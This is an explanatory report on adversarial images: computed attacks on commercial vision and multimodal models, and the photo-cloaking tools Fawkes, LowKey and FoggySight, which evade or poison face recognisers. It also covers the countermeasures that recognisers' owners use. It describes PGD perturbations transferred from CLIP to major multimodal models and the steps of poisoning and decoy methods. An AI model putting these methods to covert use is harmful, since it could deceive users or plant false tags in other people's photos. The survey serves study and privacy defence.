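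This evidence has gaps. The phishing sample included only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it would miss any computed attack that made the detector confidently wrong. An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported. Asked whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answer in their slides that they cannot prove it "(yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still repeats the claim for systems that detect intrusions into computer networks.

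Zhang and colleagues reply that computed attacks have become easy to carry out. They used a technique known since 2016, running plain PGD on several public versions of CLIP, and the resulting images worked on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. The attacker needs no new research and no access to the target model's parameters. One person can write the program for others to run, and a single image can work against several services at once.

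The two sides partly describe different situations. A visible trick is enough when it only has to fool the machine, as with the advertisers' pictures, but not when the picture also has to look innocent to people. Zhang and colleagues concede that simpler methods often achieve the same ends, but argue that trusted AI models have created a use for invisible changes, since readers must not suspect that the model processed the picture as something else. Photo tagging includes both situations. Someone hiding their own photo from a search can distort it visibly, but someone planting a false tag in another person's collection has to keep the picture looking normal.

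### Demonstrations and incidents

The successful attacks on Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision and commercial multimodal models were all tests by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that others had described as real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the US research organisation MITRE. One of its categories is attacks that academics carried out without malice, some of them on working commercial systems. According to the paper, it is often unclear who would want to carry out such an attack in real life.

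In August 2026, Bill Swearingen and a media company tested an AI-generated pattern outside the laboratory, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). They drove a Toyota covered in the pattern past a camera made by Flock, whose systems read licence plates for the police and others. A program had developed the pattern by testing versions on detection software and improving them after each failure. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective, but the video had not yet been released. The pattern was plain to see, so this attack was computed but not meant to be invisible.

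None of these cases involved a malicious attack on a photo tagger using a computed, nearly invisible perturbation. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because a victim would see an ordinary photo with a wrong tag and have little reason to suspect an attack.

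## Can people use adversarial images to avoid being recognised in photos?

People who do not want software to name them in photos can use adversarial images as protection. The person photographed is the attacker, and the face recogniser is the victim model. That person can seldom inspect the recogniser, so the protection depends on images made to fool one model also fooling another. In tests from 2020 and 2021, altered photos defeated some commercial recognisers almost completely. Other researchers soon showed that a recogniser's owner could undo this protection by retraining the model or switching to a different one.

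A face recogniser compares a new photo, the query, with a gallery of named photos. People who publish the query photo themselves can alter it first, which is called evasion. People can also alter the photos that the recogniser will store or learn from, a form of poisoning, so that it later fails to recognise them in unaltered photos. Only poisoning helps when a stranger or a security camera takes the query photo.

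### A game between user and recogniser

*Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (Oh, Fritz and Schiele, 2017) studied how people could avoid being recognised by altering the photos they upload. The test set had 4,820 pictures of the heads of 366 people, taken from Flickr albums. A recogniser based on GoogLeNet identified 87.8% of them correctly. Several attacks that had full access to the recogniser reduced its accuracy to zero within an L2 limit of 1,000, or about 2.6 levels per pixel value. Random noise, blur or a grey bar across the eyes, at the same L2 size, left accuracy at 84% or more.

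Those zeros apply when the recogniser receives the exact pixel values that the attack computed. DeepFool, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, lost most of its effect when the researchers resized the pictures and rounded the values to whole numbers, and recognition rose to 51.8%. Their own attack raises the score of the most likely wrong person above that of the right one and keeps going after the label has changed. After the same processing, the recogniser correctly named the person in only 4.0% of those pictures.

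The recogniser's owner can also blur each picture before classifying it, which raised the recognition rate to 22.2%. The user can prepare for this by averaging the attack's gradient over several blurred copies of the picture, which lowered the rate to 5.8%. With the same perturbation, the rate was 8.6% when the owner added noise instead of blur. Each side's best choice depends on what the other side does, which it doesn't know.

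Oh and colleagues therefore treat the situation as a game in which the owner tries to maximise the recognition rate and the user tries to minimise it. Each side had six options. Only two on each side matter for the solution:

| The user prepares the perturbation for | Recognition if the owner adds noise | Recognition if the owner blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Shifts, noise, blur and cropping together | 5.2% | 9.5% |

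If the user picks the upper row with probability q and the lower row otherwise, the expected recognition rate, in percent, is 5.2 + 3.4q against noise and 9.5 − 3.7q against blur. The two rates are equal, at 7.3%, when q is about 0.61. The owner's four other options do worse against this mixture, so 7.3% is the most the owner can expect. A user who always picked the upper row could only guarantee an expected rate of at most 8.6%.

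The guarantee holds only if both sides know the recogniser and each other's list of options, and the owner does not retrain the model. A user who did not know about the noise option would expect to be recognised at most 5.8% of the time, but the rate might be 8.6%. These rates are also averages over a test set, so they are weak evidence of whether a particular photo is safe.

The same work showed that a perturbation can make one recogniser fail without harming another. A user might want their own photo app to keep naming them while a stranger's system fails. Oh and colleagues made perturbations that cut GoogLeNet's recognition rate to 8.7% and raised AlexNet's from 83.8% to 97.9%. They needed full access to both networks to do this.

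### Visible patterns against unknown recognisers

*On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy* (Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues, 2021) sets out what a usable tool would need to protect photos stored with a commercial service. It has to work without the service's cooperation and without access to its recogniser, even for queries. People must still be able to tell who is in the pictures, and the owner must be able to recover the originals. The tool should also need little computing, training data and storage. Methods that compute a new perturbation for each photo fail on storage, because keeping all the perturbations to undo them later takes about as much space as keeping the originals.

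Rajabi and colleagues developed a single perturbation that can be added to many photos. They trained three small networks to recognise ten celebrities, then searched for one pattern that made all three fail on at least 70% of 200 photos. The whole process took 13 hours on a desktop computer with a graphics card, but the user has to do it only once. Clarifai's celebrity recogniser identified 87.25% of unaltered faces. It identified 37% when the pattern was added at twice its basic strength, and fewer than 6% at three times. Even at five times the basic strength, it detected a face in 98% of the pictures.

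Their other tool lays a faint mixture of unrelated pictures over the photo:

altered photo = α · original + (1 − α) · overlay

If α is 0.6, a pixel value of 100 under an overlay value of 200 becomes 140. The owner, who can rebuild the overlay from a secret key, subtracts the overlay's contribution of 80 and divides by 0.6 to get 100 back. The key also gives every photo its own overlay, because the service could compare photos that shared one and separate the overlay from the originals.

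Rajabi and colleagues report success rates above 85% for the shared pattern and above 90% for the overlays, but they also found an effective countermeasure to the shared pattern. Both tools visibly change the photo. That may be acceptable in a private archive, where the owner can reverse the change, but it makes the tools poorly suited to portraits meant for sharing with friends.

### Fawkes

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, wanted to protect people in photos they had not taken themselves. Patterned hats and glasses can do this, but the researchers considered them too conspicuous for normal use, and the existing designs required full access to the recogniser. Fawkes instead alters the photos that people post online, because companies such as Clearview AI collect those to build recognisers. It works as follows:

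1. Compute the average embedding of each of a number of strangers from a public collection of faces.
2. Choose the stranger whose average lies furthest from the embeddings of the user's photos.
3. Pair each of the user's photos with a photo of that stranger.
4. Alter the user's photo until its embedding is as close as possible to the stranger's, within a limit on visible change.

In symbols, with Φ for the face encoder, x for the user's photo and t for the stranger's, step 4 looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

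‖Φ(t) − Φ(x + δ)‖, subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) < 0.007

A recogniser trained on the altered photos associates the user's name with the wrong region of the embedding space. An unaltered photo of the user still falls in the original region, where someone else's photos are now nearer, so the recogniser labels it with that person's name. This requires someone else's photos to be nearby. Protection was 68% when the recogniser was trained to identify only two people and over 99% when it was trained to identify more than six.

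When Fawkes and the recogniser used the same encoder, the recogniser never identified the user correctly. When the encoders differed, the perturbations moved the recogniser's embeddings much less. Shan and colleagues drew on work by Demontis and colleagues to solve this. They adversarially trained the encoder they used to compute the perturbations, and protection rose to between 95% and 100%. Perturbations computed on a model that resists small perturbations transferred better, as they did with the slightly robust classifiers of Springer and colleagues.

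They also tested three commercial services with photos of one of the researchers, uploading 50 altered photos to each and then querying it with 32 unaltered ones. The table shows how often the service failed to recognise the researcher:

| Service | Perturbations from an ordinary encoder | Perturbations from an adversarially trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 34% | 100% |
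| Face++ | 0% | 100% |

A perfect score on 32 queries is compatible with a true recognition rate of up to about 9%. A test on one person also cannot show how well the tool works for others.

Unaltered photos weaken the protection quickly. In the laboratory test, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's stored photos were unaltered. Shan and colleagues proposed adding a second account under another name, filled with pictures whose embeddings resemble those of the user's real photos. The recogniser then associates embeddings like the user's with the other name. With the second account, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's photos were unaltered, although the user and the recogniser again had the same encoder in this test.

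Like *Fawkes*, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) gives evidence that altered training photos can mislead a face model. The researchers changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels in the training photos of the people they wanted to protect. The model's accuracy on those people fell to 8%, half the accuracy under an earlier method. The researchers suggest that a social network could apply such changes for all its users.

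### LowKey and the commercial services

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) doubted that the tests of Fawkes resembled real face recognition. Large systems usually search a gallery with a fixed encoder, without training on each person's photos. Their galleries contain far more than 50 pictures. Police often look through a list of 50 candidates, so a tool that only keeps the right name out of first place may not protect anyone.

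LowKey alters each photo to move its embedding as far as possible from the original's, without targeting a stranger's embedding. It uses four encoders at once and penalises visible change, as measured by LPIPS. Every step includes the face detection, cropping and resizing that a recogniser would perform. LowKey also computes the distance for a blurred copy, which favours coarser patterns that a recogniser cannot smooth away.

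Perturbations made with several encoders prevented recognition much more often than those made with one. When the researchers tested single-encoder perturbations on seven other encoders, the right person still appeared among the first 50 matches in up to 53% of searches. With the four-encoder version, the figure was 2.4% to 4.2% on four encoders that had not been used to make the perturbations.

For the commercial test, they altered the gallery photos of 100 people out of 530. The gallery for Amazon also held a million pictures of others. The table shows how often the services recognised the 100 people in unaltered query photos:

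| Gallery photos | Rekognition, first match | Rekognition, first 50 matches | Azure, first match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Saving the LowKey photos as JPEGs hardly changed these results. The Fawkes row contradicts the perfect scores Shan and colleagues had reported for the same two services. Cherepanova and colleagues tested the published Fawkes program at its highest setting and on many more people, so their result better reflects how well it protected its users at the time.

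The pictures in that table were small. On full-size photos of ten people, the strongest version of LowKey cut Rekognition's recognition rate to 11.0% for the first match and 32.5% for the first 50, and Azure's to 0%. With a weak version, Rekognition's rates were 63.0% and 94.5%, and Azure's was 75.5%. Services detect, align and shrink faces in ways that affect large pictures more, so the researchers recommend smaller ones. They also found that LowKey protected people better when the gallery held fewer photos of them. With five per person, Rekognition's rate for the first 50 matches fell from 32.5% to 11%.

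LowKey visibly alters the texture of the skin and adds spots to it, while Fawkes at its strongest setting can add what look like moustaches or lines on the nose. A slightly fainter version of LowKey raised Rekognition's rate on the small pictures from 2.4% to 17.2%. Cherepanova and colleagues suspect that no one can fool the best recognisers without a visible change. According to LowKey's website, processing takes about 30 seconds per image, and the site deletes each image afterwards.

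### Decoys from other people

Fawkes and LowKey cannot alter photos that a company has already copied. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2021) proposes hiding those photos among decoys. Other people, called protectors, alter pictures of themselves so that the embeddings are close to those of the protected person, then post them. A search for that person then returns many different names.

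Each protector computes a targeted perturbation. For a picture x and a face encoder f, they look for the δ within the budget that brings f(x + δ) closest to v, the average embedding of the protected person's photos. Aiming at the average works well because a new photo of the person is likely to have an embedding near it. If the protectors don't have the company's encoder, they compute the perturbation using several other encoders and vary the picture's brightness and cropping at each step.

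In a test with 19 people, two to four decoys per unaltered photo gave useful protection when the people making the decoys had access to the encoder. Without that access, they got Azure's recognition rate below 10% only by using strong perturbations and 36 decoys for each unaltered photo. At that ratio, someone with 20 unaltered photos already in a database would need 720 decoys, or ten from each of 72 people.

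Protectors also take a risk, because if one of them supplies most of the decoys, a search may name them instead, and they could suffer whatever the searcher had planned for the person they were protecting. Many people should therefore each supply a similar number of decoys, which takes coordination. Even then, a searcher who looks through a long list of candidates may find the right name. Evtimov and colleagues see the result as plausible deniability, and warn that it is not enough for people who must not be found.

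### Why the protection may not last

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that whoever runs the facial recognition system has the advantage of acting second. The user has to choose a perturbation before posting a photo, and cannot change it once somebody has copied the file. The system's owner chooses a model afterwards and, if it fails, can keep the photos and try another model later. A person's face changes slowly, so old photos stay useful for a long time.

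The order is reversed when someone alters a query photo, because the recogniser is already in use and the user can adapt the photo to it. But this advantage lasts only if the service processes the photo just once. A service that keeps the photo can run it through a newer recogniser later, so the same problem affects posted photos under either strategy.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one person altered all their gallery photos. With an ordinary encoder called WebFace, the recogniser misidentified people who used Fawkes or LowKey in 55% to 77% of queries, compared with 8% for everyone else.

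The researchers then took the role of an owner who knows about the tools. Fawkes and LowKey are available to anyone, so the owner can use them to alter a public set of faces, then train the encoder to give the altered and unaltered pictures of each person the same name. After this training, users of the tools were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The task is easier than ordinary adversarial training because these perturbations stay fixed while the encoder trains. The researchers also trained a detector that found 99.8% of the altered pictures, with hardly any false alarms. An owner could use it to discard altered photos and keep any unaltered ones of the same person.

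An owner who knows nothing about the tools can also defeat them by changing encoders. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the encoder on which it computed its perturbations. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its new source encoder and worked on several older ones. But it failed on MagFace, an encoder published in March 2021, and on a version of CLIP that the researchers adapted to faces. LowKey worked on MagFace but not on the adapted CLIP.

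Radiya-Dixit and colleagues take these results as evidence that protection fades as models improve, but MagFace and CLIP both existed before version 1.0 of Fawkes, so its failure on them shows limited transfer to different encoders rather than decay over time. A companion test on ImageNet gives more direct evidence of fading. Images made with PGD on four networks available in 2015 transferred well to other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

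### Can better tools keep up?

Shan and colleagues, who developed Fawkes, wrote that a later workaround might expose photos altered today, and described their system as a first step. They also expected perturbations to improve along with recognisers. When they tried Fawkes against an encoder with much more adversarial training than their own, protection fell to 64%, but a more visible perturbation restored it to 100%.

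An update of this kind helps only with new photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues simulated a user who had altered half of their photos with the first version of Fawkes and the rest with version 1.0. The encoder that version 1.0 had defeated completely now had an error rate of only 6%, because it could recognise the user from the older half. Even one unaltered photo among many altered ones sharply reduced the protection, since a recogniser that looks for the nearest match needs only one good photo.

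Evtimov and colleagues instead expect companies to avoid models that resist perturbations, because such models tend to be less accurate on ordinary photos, and few customers would accept lower accuracy just to identify a small number of protected people. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy with a system that runs MagFace first and uses a more resistant model only when MagFace finds no confident match. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photos needed the second model, and the system was at least as accurate overall as MagFace alone.

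Decoys are the only one of these methods that addresses photos already in a database. But the database's owner can ignore every photo posted after the first of these tools appeared and match new pictures against the older ones, so the decoys never enter the search. This tactic works only against people who had photos online by then. Others, including many who were children at the time, could still benefit from altering everything they post, provided that nobody else posts an unaltered picture with their name. Cherepanova and colleagues also warn that a specially designed recogniser may get around LowKey, and they hope its users will remain careful about what they publish.

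These studies tested recognition services sold to businesses, or models that the researchers ran themselves, rather than the face tagging inside a photo app or social network. The companies may also have replaced their models since 2021. Shan and colleagues explicitly assume that the recogniser's owner has no direct access to the user's own photos, which excludes a social network that receives them. If a phone backs up the original before the user alters a copy, the photo app already has the unaltered face. Users have even less control over a friend's album, because the friend takes the pictures and supplies the name. Shan and colleagues therefore advise users to remove their names from other people's photos and to use privacy laws to have pictures taken down. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that only legal limits on face recognition can protect people whose photos are already online.
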